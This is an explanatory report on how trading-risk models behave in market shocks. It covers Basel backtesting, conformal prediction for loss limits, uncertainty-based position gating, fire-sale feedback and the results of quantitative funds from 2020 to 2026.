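In its review, BIS's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms*, the Basel Committee confirms that exceedances raised multipliers in several jurisdictions but gives no counts. It expects the newer rules, agreed in 2019, to make capital requirements less sensitive to market stress because they no longer add a VaR based on recent data. Backtests will still affect the multiplier. Abboud and colleagues believe the new rules leave regulators free to repeat the 2020 relief, but the Committee says the discretion for crises does not cover bank-wide exceedances.

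The relief may have been sensible policy, but it made the backtest less useful for monitoring models. Regulators excluded the three weeks in which the models performed worst, so a bank's later exception count no longer showed how well its model had performed in an unfamiliar market.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of almost any model into an interval with a stated chance of containing the outcome. In the split version, the developer trains the model on one part of the data and measures its errors on another, the calibration set. The size of those errors determines the width of the interval.

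Suppose the calibration set has 99 days and the interval should contain the outcome 90% of the time. The developer sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 90th. If that error is 1.6 percentage points and tomorrow's forecast is +0.2%, the interval runs from −1.4% to +1.8%. Tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument does not require normally distributed errors or even a good model, though a bad model will produce a wide interval.

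Conformal prediction requires exchangeable data, which means that shuffling the dates would leave the data just as probable. Market data are not exchangeable because volatile days cluster. Suppose the calibration errors are normally distributed with a volatility of 1%, so the 90% interval is ±1.64%. If volatility jumps to 4%, outcomes fall outside the interval on 68% of days instead of 10%.

### Adaptive conformal inference

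Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the interval after every outcome. The rule is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target share of misses and α(t) is the share the method uses to set the interval on day t. A lower α(t) gives a wider interval. The error term err(t) is 1 if the outcome on day t falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how strongly the method reacts.

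With a 10% target and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Bringing α(t) from 0.10 to zero would take about 22 misses in a row, almost the entire length of the 2020 slide. With a step size of 0.05, three misses push α(t) below zero, and the interval becomes useless because it is unbounded and contains every possible outcome. Each day after that raises α(t) by only 0.005, so the interval stays unbounded for about seven trading days.

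In the earlier example, where volatility jumps from 1% to 4%, the smaller step widens the interval too slowly. If the calibration set stays the same, α(t) falls on average to about 0.037 after 23 trading days. This widens the interval from ±1.6% to ±2.1%, but it would need to be ±6.6% to reach the target coverage. Outcomes still fall outside the interval on about 60% of days. A real system would also update its forecasts and calibration set, which would help.

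The method has a guarantee that holds for any data, however the market behaves. Over T days, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α(1) is the starting value. The reason is that α(t) can never move far below 0 or above 1. An unbounded interval cannot miss, and an empty one always does, so each pushes α(t) back. Since every miss and every hit moves α(t) by a known amount, the two must balance over time.

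| Step size | Bound over 21 days | Bound over one year | Time until the bound is 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | above 100 points | 72 points | 72 years |
| 0.05 | 90 points | 7.5 points | 7.5 years |

With a target miss rate of 10%, a gap of 90 percentage points means that the interval could miss every day. At both step sizes, the guarantee therefore allows a miss on every day of a one-month crisis. This is the worst case, and typical results are much better.

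Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of daily volatility for 12 US stocks. They plotted the results for four stocks on which a fixed version had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008. The adaptive version stayed close to its 90% target on all 12. But they measured its accuracy over two-year windows, in which a bad month is hard to see. Fifteen misses in 21 days, instead of the expected two, would lower the two-year average only from 90% to about 87%.

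A correct average can also hide errors that cancel out. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) acknowledges an earlier criticism that α(t) may swing between values that are too low and too high. Their newer method, DtACI, runs several step sizes in parallel and favours those that have worked best recently, so it can switch to a larger step after a sudden change, but only once it has observed some misses.

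A 99% limit reacts to much less evidence but takes longer to recover. With a 1% target and a step size of 0.005, three misses in quick succession make the limit unbounded. Each later day then raises α(t) by only 0.00005, so the limit stays unbounded for about 97 trading days, or four and a half months. A developer can avoid this by capping the limit at the largest past error, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

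### Loss limits from 2018 to 2024

Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, compared several of these methods on a broad index of US shares, using data from March 1990 to December 2024. Schmitt trained and tuned the models on data up to early 2018 and tested them on the remaining 1,751 trading days, which include the 2020 crash.

Three base models forecast the daily VaR. Historical simulation used the past 500 days, while a GARCH model and a set of boosted trees were refitted every 21 days. A calibrator then added a buffer to each forecast, based on how far past losses were above or below the forecast limit.

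Schmitt's own calibrator gives every past day a weight:

weight = e^(−λ × age) × e^(−distance² / (2h²))

The first factor gives more weight to recent days, and the second to days when the market resembled today's, judged by volatility over the past 21 days and the average size of moves over the past five. The settings λ and h control how quickly the two factors fall. Time weighting uses only the first factor, and regime weighting uses both. Because the weights depend on market conditions known the evening before, the buffer can change before the first exceedance.

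The table shows the share of days on which the loss exceeded the 99% limit, with the average limit in brackets as a percentage of the portfolio.

| Calibration | Historical simulation | GARCH | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83% (3.41%) | 1.94% (2.60%) | 4.05% (1.98%) |
| Adaptive, 2021 method | 1.48% (4.57%) | 1.14% (3.30%) | 1.14% (3.79%) |
| Time weighting | 0.86% (4.93%) | 0.86% (3.25%) | 0.91% (3.75%) |
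| Regime weighting | 0.63% (5.21%) | 0.63% (3.81%) | 0.80% (3.13%) |

Without calibration, the boosted trees were by far the worst, with losses exceeding the limit on about 71 days instead of the expected 17 or 18. Adaptive calibration reduced this to 20 days and regime weighting to 14, but both required a much wider limit. An investor willing to lose more than $1 million on 1% of days could hold about $50 million of shares under the uncalibrated limit, $32 million with regime weighting and $26 million with adaptive calibration. The $50 million position would be too large for that investor, because losses exceeded the uncalibrated limit about four times as often as intended.

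DtACI did worse than the older adaptive method at the 99% level, with exceedance rates between 1.54% and 1.88%. Schmitt attributes this to DtACI's 252-day calibration window, in which only two or three losses determine the limit.

### Calm and volatile days

Schmitt also divided the test days into five equal groups by the market's volatility over the preceding 21 days. The table gives the share of days with exceedances in each group, where the target is 1%.

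| Base model and calibration | Calmest | Second | Third | Fourth | Most volatile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation, adaptive | 1.71% | 0.57% | 0.57% | 2.29% | 2.29% |
| Historical simulation, regime weighting | 1.42% | 0.57% | 0.00% | 0.29% | 0.86% |
| GARCH, adaptive | 2.85% | 1.43% | 0.29% | 0.86% | 0.29% |
| GARCH, regime weighting | 1.42% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 0.29% | 0.57% |
| Boosted trees, adaptive | 1.71% | 1.14% | 0.86% | 0.86% | 1.14% |
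| Boosted trees, regime weighting | 1.14% | 0.57% | 0.57% | 0.57% | 1.14% |

Regime weighting helped most with historical simulation, the slowest of the three base models. In the most volatile group, it reduced the exceedance rate from 2.29% to 0.86%, but each group has only about 350 days, so this is a drop from eight exceedances to three. Schmitt found the same pattern across 16 portfolios of US shares, with average rates of 1.64% for adaptive calibration and 0.82% for regime weighting. The 16 portfolios add less support than their number suggests, because most US shares fall on the same days. With boosted trees, regime weighting did not reduce exceedances in the most volatile group, and across the 16 portfolios it was slightly worse than adaptive calibration, although its average limit was lower.

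The calmest group had more exceedances than the target in every row. Schmitt sorted the days by earlier volatility, so when a crash begins in a quiet market, its first losses count as failures on calm days. The most volatile group contains the later part of a crisis, when the models' data already include some large losses. A low rate in that group therefore does not show that the limit held when conditions changed.

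Exceedances also tended to be predictable, which they should not be. Schmitt tested whether information from earlier days, including recent exceedances, helps to predict the next one. At the 99% level, historical simulation failed this test with all six calibrators in the study. Boosted trees passed only with the 2021 adaptive method, and that combination passed for just five of the 16 portfolios. GARCH passed with four of the six calibrators. A buffer can correct the average number of exceedances, but it does not make a slow forecast react faster.

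### The worst weeks

Losses can exceed a limit at the right average rate over seven years, yet the limit can still fail on most days of a crash. A rate of 1% allows 17 exceedances in Schmitt's test period. If all 17 fell within the 23 trading days of the 2020 slide, the limit would have failed on three-quarters of those days.

The real concentration was smaller but considerable. Schmitt gives no separate count for 2020, but in the Federal Reserve study, historical simulation had eight exceedances on the S&P 500 in the first quarter of that year, or 13% of trading days. Schmitt's version, before calibration, had about 32 in seven years. The two studies used slightly different indices and lengths of history, but the comparison suggests that about a quarter of the exceedances in seven years occurred in those three months.

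Weighting by similar regimes could reduce this concentration if the calibration data contained a similar regime. For boosted trees, Schmitt used a calibration window of 756 trading days (three years). In March 2020 that window reached back only to 2017 and left out the financial crisis, the closest match in volatility, so the most similar days available were those of the crash itself.

The calibrated limit cannot exceed the forecast plus the largest past error in the window. Suppose the trees forecast a limit of 3% on 12 March and 4% on 16 March. The 9.5% fall on 12 March exceeded the forecast by 6.5 points. If that was the largest error in the window, the limit for 16 March could be at most 10.5%, but the market fell 12% that day.

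Schmitt included a safeguard that drops the similarity factor when a few past days have nearly all the weight. However, it uses only relative weights, much as a hidden Markov model rescales its state probabilities. If all past days are equally unlike today, their relative weights are equal and the safeguard does not activate. The total weight before rescaling would show the problem, because it is close to zero when nothing in the window resembles the current market.

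Standard conformal theory sets a 99% limit to infinity when the total weight is below 99, or roughly 99 recent, closely matching days. Schmitt's formula uses the largest past error instead, which gives the investor a usable limit but loses the 99% guarantee. The next error has a 1 in 51 chance of being the largest yet with 50 comparable days, about twice the intended rate, and a 1 in 2 chance with only one.

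If a new regime resembles nothing before it, the only comparable days are those within the regime itself. A finite 99% loss limit then needs 99 trading days of data, more than four times the length of the 2020 slide. A 90% limit needs only nine days and would have been available on the evening of 3 March 2020. But the largest daily fall in those nine days was 4.4%, and falls of up to 12% followed within two weeks.

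## Turning low confidence into smaller positions

An investor who doubts a model's forecasts can shrink every position, shrink only the most doubtful ones, switch the strategy off, or let people take over. Suppose a ranking model's portfolio has 20 positions of $5 million each. Halving them all leaves $50 million invested, while cutting the three most doubtful ones by 30% leaves $95.5 million. Switching the strategy off leaves nothing invested, and if people take over, the amount depends on who is in charge that day. Every response avoids some losses and gives up some gains, and the balance depends heavily on how quickly positions return to normal.

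### Scaling by volatility

Volatility scaling shrinks or enlarges the whole portfolio to keep its risk steady:

exposure = target volatility / estimated volatility

A common estimate is an exponentially weighted average, which updates the variance (the square of volatility) every evening:

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (today's return)²

Suppose the volatility target and the volatility estimate are both 0.8% a day, so exposure is 100%. A 5% fall in one day raises the estimated variance from 0.64 to 2.10 and the volatility estimate to 1.45%, which cuts exposure to 55%. The full position still takes the 5% loss, because the estimate changes only afterwards.

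The estimate falls much more slowly than it rises. Suppose it peaks at 4%, giving an exposure of 20%, and true volatility then drops to 1%. The excess variance shrinks by an average of 6% a day. After 20 trading days, 29% of it remains, the estimate is still 2.3%, and exposure is only about 35%. Exposure takes 48 days to reach 60%.

A rough calculation for 2020 shows that scaling would have reduced both the losses in the crash and the gains in the rebound. It starts with an estimate of 0.8% before 24 February, uses the S&P 500's main daily moves up to 20 March, and treats the remaining days as flat, so it slightly overstates exposure. Exposure would have been at most 53% by the evening of 27 February, before the index fell by another quarter. Over the falls of 9, 12 and 16 March, a fully invested portfolio would have lost 26% and the scaled portfolio at most 10%. By the low on 23 March, exposure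 would have been at most 18%, so the scaled portfolio would have gained only about 3% over the next three sessions, while the index gained 17.6%.

Volatility scaling does not protect against a model that fails in an ordinary market. If a ranking reverses while prices move as much as before, the volatility estimate and the exposure stay the same.

### The FinRL turbulence halt

A cruder rule is to sell everything on a sufficiently unusual day. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 trading agent for the 30 Dow Jones shares, now mainly of historical interest. The agent became part of FinRL, an open-source library for trading with reinforcement learning. It combines three learning algorithms, using the Sharpe ratio to compare them, but a fixed rule can override it. When the turbulence index of the 30 shares exceeds a threshold,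 the agent sells all its shares and buys nothing until the index is back below the threshold.

Yang and colleagues reported that the halt limited the agent's losses in the crash of March 2020. This is plausible, since even a simple turbulence index would have raised an alarm early in the slide. But their simulation assumed that the agent could always sell quickly at the closing price without moving it, which is least realistic on the days when the halt applies.

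The halt also treats rises and falls alike. Because the index squares returns, the 9.3% rise on 13 March 2020 was about as extreme as the 9.5% fall the day before. Yet the agent's reward formula assumes that all share prices will fall during a halt. And because the index uses one day's returns, the agent can re-enter the market after a single quiet day in the middle of a crisis.

*A Novel Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Automated Stock Trading System* (2022) sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of past index values. If future days resemble past ones, this would halt trading on about 25 days a year. Yang and colleagues assume a cost of 0.1% per trade, so selling the whole portfolio and buying it back 25 times would cost about 5% a year. The 2022 paper specifies only that the agent stops trading during a halt. If the agent keeps its shares, it avoids this cost but is not protected from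 a crash.

### Dividing by uncertainty, or capping it

An investor could also divide each position by the model's uncertainty about that share. Suppose the model's top-ranked share has an expected gain of 2% and an uncertainty score of 0.10, while a middling share has an expected gain of 0.5% and a score of 0.04. With equal positions, the expected gain is 1.25%. Dividing by uncertainty puts 71% of the money into the middling share and lowers the expected gain to 0.93%.

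Sanderink found that this pattern is typical of rankers. On the median date, the correlation between a share's uncertainty score and the strength of its signal was 0.616. The possible error is largest for shares at the top and bottom of a ranking, which are also the ones the portfolio trades. The ranker was more accurate among the shares with the highest uncertainty scores. Dividing position sizes by the score therefore shrinks the best positions most, and Sanderink reports that it hurt performance.

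The overlap with signal strength seems to be the main problem. When Sanderink removed the influence of rank from the score, its correlation with signal strength fell to 0.317, while it kept 92.5% of its ability to predict errors. Among the policies with a gate in the table below, sizing positions by an adjusted score of this kind gave the best Sharpe ratio.

Sanderink instead recommends a cap that reduces a position by 30% if the share's uncertainty score is in the top 15% on that date. With 84 shares, the cap affects at most 13, so at least seven of the portfolio's 20 positions keep their full size. Total exposure therefore falls by no more than about 20%, which is too little to protect the portfolio when the whole ranking fails.

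### Switching the strategy off

A gate switches a whole strategy on or off according to a confidence or health score. Sanderink's gate uses a rescaled version of the health score, which depends mostly on how well past rankings turned out. The strategy trades when the rescaled score is at least 0.20 and otherwise holds nothing. It held nothing on 47.2% of days.

The gate was right less often than Sanderink suggests. Sanderink reports 80% precision on bad days, defined as days when the latest matured RankIC was not positive. If 80% of the days when the gate stopped trading had been bad, at least 38% of all days would have been bad, but only 34% were. The 80% must therefore be the share of traded days that were good, compared with 66% of all days. By the same arithmetic, about half of the days when the gate stopped trading were good.

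The table shows the results of several policies.

| Policy | Sharpe ratio, whole period | Worst drawdown, March–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, equal positions | 2.73 | 7.4% |
| No gate, smaller positions in volatile shares | 2.61 | 8.8% |
| Gate, equal positions | 1.93 | 7.4% |
| Gate, smaller positions in volatile shares | 1.89 | 8.4% |
| Gate, positions sized by adjusted uncertainty | 1.99 | 6.0% |
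| Gate, smaller positions in volatile shares, cap | 1.88 | 6.7% |

Sanderink's chosen policy, in the last row, has a Sharpe ratio almost a third lower than the ungated portfolio's, but its drawdown in the 2024 episode was 0.7 percentage points smaller. With equal positions, the gate did not reduce the drawdown. Most of the improvement over the ungated portfolio with volatility sizing came from the cap, which lowered the drawdown from 8.4% to 6.7%. These drawdowns are based on only three monthly returns, so even their order could be due to chance.

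Sanderink's *When Alpha Breaks* gives the chosen policy a Sharpe ratio of 1.877 in the abstract but 0.884 in the introduction, so the Sharpe ratios are also somewhat uncertain. The returns lost by using the gate may be overstated, because if hindsight in the choice of shares inflated the ranker's returns, it also inflated those lost returns.

Sanderink defends the gate as insurance against trading on a broken model, even one that happens to make money. The investor could move the money to another strategy while the gate is off, which would recover some of the lost return. On the published figures alone, an investor interested only in returns would have done better without the gate.

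Sanderink also tested scaling exposure continuously with the health score. This reduced the drawdown in a crisis by about 60%, but the holdout Sharpe ratio was −0.34, compared with 0.93 for the chosen policy. Sanderink concludes that a gate should be on or off, because a gradual one keeps exposure low during the recovery. But the on-off gate with equally sized positions did nearly as badly, at −0.32, so the difference may come from how the policies sized individual positions. The gated figures also cover just five months.

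The gate would have stayed on throughout the April 2026 tariff episode because its score never fell below 0.247. A separate automatic rule cut exposure to about 15% of normal on 13 April, 11 days after the tariff announcement. It was triggered by a high population stability index and poor recent rankings, with only one of the previous four weeks positive. Between 30 March and 20 April, the portfolio lost 13.7% in simulated live trading while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.1%. Sanderink does not treat this as evidence of performance because the period was short and the trading records had errors.

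### The gate in eight market periods

Sanderink checked the gate in eight periods between 2018 and 2024 and compared it with a gate based on the VIX. The VIX gate counts as off for a period if the index was in the top third of its past-year range on more than half of the days.

| Period | Average 20-day RankIC | Days with Sanderink's gate off | Sanderink's gate | VIX gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.088 | 61.8% | correctly on | correctly on |
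| 2019 | 0.122 | 14.7% | correctly on | false alarm |
| June–December 2020 | 0.062 | 47.3% | correctly on | correctly on |
| January–September 2021 | −0.040 | 73.4% | missed failure | correctly off |
| January–June 2022 | −0.024 | 85.5% | correctly off | correctly off |
| January–June 2023 | 0.104 | 10.5% | correctly on | false alarm |
| July–December 2023 | 0.034 | 39.7% | correctly on | false alarm |
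| March–July 2024 | −0.013 | 76.2% | correctly off | correctly off |

The panel leaves out the COVID crash. Its 2020 period starts in June, more than two months after the market low, and covers the recovery. The ranker worked in those months, but the gate was off on nearly half of the days. The gate still counts as correct because Sanderink judges each period by the average gate score, which was 0.375. In the crash itself, the gate would have reacted slowly because of the 20-day wait for results.

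Sanderink's gate was right in seven of the eight periods and the VIX gate in five. With only eight periods, a difference of two is weak evidence that Sanderink's gate is better. Judging each period by whether the gate was off on most days would also give Sanderink's gate seven, but its error would move from 2021 to 2018.

The VIX gate's three errors were all false alarms in periods when the ranker worked. In the first half of 2023, for example, Sanderink puts the VIX on average at the 97th percentile of its range for the past year. That figure looks wrong, because the VIX was falling in those months and was mostly below its 2022 levels. If Sanderink's percentiles are wrong or inverted, some or all of the false alarms may be due to data errors. The general case against a VIX gate doesn't depend on these false alarms, because a ranker can work when the VIX is high, and Sanderink found only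 a weak negative correlation (−0.115) between the VIX and the quality of the day's ranking.

### Handing over to people

People can recognise a broken data feed and use information that the model lacks, such as the news that a government is about to close businesses. But handing control to them takes time, and most of the trading halts in March 2020 came within minutes of the market opening. A handover also doesn't settle what the people should do, unless somebody has decided that in advance.

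*Quant Bust 2020* (Kakushadze, 2020) describes how such a handover can go wrong. Many quantitative funds bet that similar shares will move back together after drifting apart. If one of two similar shares falls 5% more than the other, the fund buys it and sells the other short. In March 2020, investors sold index funds and futures, which pushed such pairs further apart. A fund that doubled its bet when the gap reached 10% then had twice as much at stake if the gap grew to 15%.

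Once losses exceeded the fund's limit, the manager began to close positions, typically "haphazardly" in Kakushadze's account. The manager was selling what the model had just bought, at poor prices and in a market with few buyers. Kakushadze, a practitioner writing within weeks of the crash, explains this mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurred. The managers in the account also took over after large losses. Managers who take over at an early warning, with a written plan, might do better.

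Kakushadze also points to the investor Bill Ackman, whose bet on a crash returned almost 100 times its cost. Ackman used his own judgement, but he was making a separate bet, not taking over from a model. We also can't infer much from one famous success about how the many people who made other bets fared.

A handover can also mean repairing the model rather than trading by hand, but urgent repairs carry their own risks. Sanderink replaced the ranker three times between 30 March and 7 April 2026, partly because of the alerts. One version lasted a day, and the log for those days also records a bug that left two inputs without values.

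### When many investors sell at once

A rule that protects one investor may do harm if many investors follow it. Similar models could give the same warning, leading their owners to sell together, which would deepen the fall that caused the warning.

Warnings should be less alike across funds when they come from model-specific signals instead of market-wide ones. Two funds that estimate the S&P 500's volatility with the same formula get the same number on the same evening. Health scores based on different rankings may differ widely, though less so if the portfolios hold the same shares or the rankers start from the same pretrained model.

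Funds that receive the same warning may sell at different times, because a fund without debt can wait, while one that has borrowed heavily may be forced to sell. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and holds $300 million of shares, and its lender lets it hold shares worth at most three times its own money. If the shares fall 10%, the fund loses $30 million. It then has $70 million of its own money and may hold only $210 million of shares, so it has to sell $60 million of the $270 million it has left.

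The effect on prices depends on how many buyers remain. Suppose that after every 1% fall, funds sell $10 billion of shares, and that this pushes prices down by another 0.3%. A 5% shock then becomes 5% + 1.5% + 0.45% and so on, or 7.1% in total. In general,

total fall = initial fall / (1 − m)

where m is the further fall caused by each 1% fall. If m is 0.8, the 5% shock becomes 25%. If m reaches 1, the selling has no natural end. A market can move towards that point in a crisis as buyers withdraw, so m may be small in normal times and still be dangerous.

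Simulated markets have similar tipping points. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) cites an earlier model by Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen in which the market enters a liquidity crisis once the feedback between price moves and the supply of orders becomes strong enough. It also cites a Bank of England model in which fast traders deepen a fall by withdrawing from the market. Similar rules can therefore worsen a shock by leading traders to withdraw, as well as by leading them to sell at the same time.

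### August 2007

The best-known case of simultaneous selling by quantitative funds occurred in the week of 6 August 2007, when many funds that bought some US shares and shorted others had unprecedented losses. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, analysed fund returns and simulated a typical strategy. They suggest that one or more large funds quickly closed their positions, probably because a lender demanded more collateral or a manager had to cut risk. Closing these positions pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds held and pushed up the prices of those they had shorted. Those funds lost money and had to close positions too.

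In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to look for the sales. Their simulations suggest a first wave on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the open until 1 p.m. Both started with financial shares and with portfolios based on two standard measures, the ratio of book value to market price and recent changes in earnings. Khandani and Lo also infer that market-makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily withdrew capital, starting on 8 August.

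This episode supports the idea that when funds hold similar portfolios, one fund's sales can cause losses for many. It is weaker evidence about model warnings, because the first seller probably acted in response to losses or borrowing, and nothing suggests that a shared measure of model uncertainty rose. Khandani and Lo infer the seller's identity and motive from price patterns, and present them as a hypothesis.

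### Volatility funds in March 2020

Volatility-targeting funds fit the argument more closely, because their rule responds directly to a shared signal. *Volatility-targeting strategies and the market sell-off* (Vassallo, Hermans and Kostka, 2020) reports estimates of up to $2 trillion in some form of volatility strategy worldwide, including about $300 billion in some 100 risk parity funds, which spread risk across several kinds of assets. Low volatility before the pandemic had made such strategies more popular and allowed them to hold large positions just before the crash.

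The funds' sales could have been large, but still small compared with the whole market. By Kakushadze's figures, US shares were worth about $34.5 trillion at their peak and lost about $12 trillion. If the funds had held their entire $2 trillion in US shares, without borrowing, and sold 80% of it, they would have sold $1.6 trillion, or less than 5% of the market's peak value. Much of the money was in other countries or assets, which would have reduced their sales of US shares, although borrowing could have increased them.

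The timing also limits their role. In the rough calculation with a decay of 0.94, exposure is down to 21% or less by the evening of 13 March, so funds with that rule would have had little left to sell in the final week of the slide. They may well have deepened the earlier falls, but how much depends on how strongly their sales moved prices, which these figures do not measure.

Margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more collateral, may have forced other investors to sell as well. Kakushadze attributes the crash mainly to ordinary investors who don't short shares, because market-neutral share funds managed just $76 billion at the end of 2019. When the market-neutral funds closed their positions, they mostly disturbed the relationships between similar shares. That disturbance could badly hurt a model that ranks stocks, even if it barely affected the index.

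### Fund loss limits in 2026

A multi-strategy fund divides its money between many independent teams of traders, called pods. The Hindustan Times reported in November 2026 that many such funds make a pod start closing positions once it has lost more than 5%, and may shut it down if it loses more than 7.5%. If a pod holds positions worth five times its capital, a 1% move against it is enough to reach the first limit.

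For a single team, these limits are a reasonable test of skill. Suppose a team's returns are normally distributed with a yearly volatility of 5%. The team has a 32% chance of being down 5% at some point within a year if it has no skill, and a 9% chance if its Sharpe ratio is 1. For the 7.5% limit, the chances are 13% and 2%. The limit stops unskilled teams much more often than skilled ones, but it also closes some good strategies at a loss.

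The calculation for one team does not cover a loss that hits many teams at once. The ten largest multi-strategy funds control about $2.2 trillion of positions, including those bought with borrowed money, and many of their trades depend on artificial intelligence (AI). A team that trades copper may be making the same underlying bet as one that buys shares in data-centre companies. In October 2026, a sell-off in technology shares led to forced sales across the industry. By 9 November, hedge funds had 32% of their books exposed to AI, down from 47% in June.

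The forced sales show that separate teams can end up selling at the same time. It is less clear whether they made the market fall further. The newspaper reports that managers had already sold so much that they had little left to sell when technology shares plunged again on 5 November, and it does not attribute that day's fall to them. Earlier forced selling could still have deepened the October decline, but nobody has published a measurement of that effect.

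### Trading against a predictable rule

A fixed rule has another drawback if outsiders know it. A fund that promises twice a share's daily return must buy after a rise and sell after a fall. A fund with $100 million of its own money holds $200 million of shares, and loses $20 million when the share falls 10%. It then has $80 million and needs only $160 million of shares, so it must sell $20 million of the $180 million it still holds. Other traders can work this out during the day and sell first.

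*Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) studies 16 leveraged funds that were launched in South Korea on 27 May 2026 and tracked Samsung Electronics or SK Hynix, which together make up half of the Korean share index. Within six weeks, all 16 funds traded below their starting price, the worst by 43%. In the paper's model, speculators profit from the funds' forced trades and make the price moves larger. The funds' losses alone do not prove this, because falling share prices would also have caused losses. A trading model with a known volatility threshold is vulnerable to the same kind of speculation.

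### Slower rules, varied thresholds and spare capital

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) tests two ways to reduce losses from simultaneous selling in a simulated market where software agents manage clients' money. When every agent follows a volatility target, varying the agents' settings reduces extreme losses from such selling by 65%, while spreading trades over five days reduces them by only 19%. Varying the settings works better because it makes the agents respond differently to the volatility they all see, while slower trading leaves that shared signal unchanged.

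For rules based on losses, the paper recommends slower trading. Clients hold different portfolios, so they already reach their loss limits at different times. But reaching a limit triggers a large sale, and spreading that sale out makes it less likely to push other clients past their own limits. The results come from six simulation runs and depend on how the simulated prices respond to selling. The 65% figure has a margin of error of 20 percentage points.

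Different volatility thresholds could have spread out funds' sales in 2020. In the rough calculation, the volatility estimate passes 1.4% by 27 February and 3% by 12 March. Funds with thresholds between these levels would have sold over about two weeks instead of on one day.

Slower selling may help the market at the seller's expense. Suppose a fund sells one fifth of a position at each of five daily closes while the market falls 3% a day. It receives about 6% less than if it had sold everything at the first close. A fund that expects its competitors to sell quickly therefore has a reason to sell quickly too, even if all of them would be better off selling slowly.

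Spare capital avoids this conflict by removing the need to sell. In the borrowing example, the fund held shares worth three times its own money. If it had held one and a half times its own money in shares, a 10% fall would have left it with $85 million of its own money and $135 million of shares, a ratio far below the lender's limit. But it would earn only half as much from the same forecasts in good years. Spare capital has to be in place before the shock, when it looks most wasteful because volatility is low.

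### Rules for firms and markets

Rules on algorithmic trading deal mainly with faulty orders from individual firms. A US rule of 2010 requires brokers to check orders against limits before sending them to an exchange. EU rules that took effect in 2018 require firms to test their algorithms and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Unlike a gate, this kill function does not sell the positions a firm already holds. Neither the US rule nor the EU rules require firms to use different models or thresholds from one another.

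In 2011, US bank regulators issued model-risk guidance that called for independent checks of models and continued monitoring of their results. These measures address a different weakness, that a ranker can stop working, but the guidance was for banks, and many trading models belong to hedge funds. It also applies to each institution's models separately, so two banks could each have a well-tested model and still sell the same shares on the same day.

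In 2024, the Financial Stability Board warned that wide use of the same AI models and data could make trading more correlated and worsen market stress. Its recommendations focused mainly on better data and monitoring by the authorities, rather than limits on how similar firms' models may be.

Trading halts are the main tool that acts on everyone at once. *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* gives the Korean threshold as a fall of 8%, close to the first US threshold of 7%. A halt gives buyers time to return and people time to check a model, but it does not remove the reason to sell. A fund facing a lender's demand still has to meet it when trading resumes.

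## How trading funds fared in market shocks, 2020 to 2026

Quantitative funds, which rely mainly on computer models to trade, had very different results in the market shocks of 2020 to 2026. In the first ten months of 2020, one Renaissance fund lost about 27% and one D.E. Shaw fund gained 23%. Returns alone do not show whether a fund's model recognised that the market had changed, or whether the fund cut its risk in time. Most of the evidence on either point comes from what managers told investors afterwards.

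### Gains and losses in 2020

The table gives results from Bloomberg's *Renaissance, Two Sigma See Losses as Quant Giants Navigate Chaos* (2020). The averages come from Aurum, a firm that tracks 480 computer-driven hedge funds.

| Fund | Return, January to October 2020 |
|---|---|
| Renaissance, long-biased | about −20% |
| Renaissance, global shares | about −25% |
| Renaissance, market-neutral | about −27% |
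| Two Sigma, risk premia | −11.5% |
| Two Sigma, absolute return | −2.7% |
| Two Sigma, absolute-return macro | −23% |
| D.E. Shaw, Composite | about +15% |
| D.E. Shaw, Oculus | +23% |
| Average quant fund | about −1% |
| Average market-neutral quant fund | −3.1% |

The average quant fund nearly broke even, so Renaissance's losses were far from typical. Results also varied widely within Two Sigma, where another fund, Spectrum, was up 5% for the year by mid-November.

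Renaissance told investors that its funds had too little hedging in the March 2020 crash, then too much in the rebound from April to June because its models had "overcompensated" for the earlier trouble. Hedging this way can lose more money than not hedging. For example, a hypothetical fund owns $100 million of shares and sells $40 million of index futures short as a hedge. If the market falls 34%, the fund loses $20.4 million. It then raises the hedge to $60 million, and the market rises 30%. The shares gain $19.8 million, but the hedge loses $18 million. The fund is down 18.6% overall, compared with 14.2% if it had not hedged.

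By this account, the models responded to the crash too late and were still responding to it when the market recovered. The timing of the losses is consistent with this. Renaissance's Institutional Equities fund was down 12% for the year in March, according to The Next Web's *This $350M ‘quant fund’ played the stock market using real-time data* (2020). If this is the long-biased fund in the table, it lost a further 9% after that, mostly while US shares were rising. However, hedging against the market probably doesn't fully explain the losses, because the market-neutral fund, which should depend least on the market's direction, lost the most.

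AlphaSimplex, a firm that follows price trends, reacted faster. Its system sped up its moves out of shares and into commodities and bonds, according to *How adaptive models got AlphaSimplex through the Covid crisis*. Suppose an index has risen 10% over the past 100 days and 2% over the past 20. A rule that sells when the 100-day gain is gone would sell after a fall of about 9%, while a 20-day rule would sell after a fall of about 2%. The faster rule also sells in many harmless dips. It can cut risk early without recognising that the regime is new, so AlphaSimplex's speed is little evidence that its system recognised a new regime.

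Michael Heldmann, a manager of share portfolios quoted in *Model misfires raise questions over training data*, also favoured recent data. He said that models built on long histories failed "pretty spectacularly" in 2020. This is one manager's judgement, and short histories also have a drawback, since a model trained only on the years since 2010 had no examples of a crisis on the scale of 2008.

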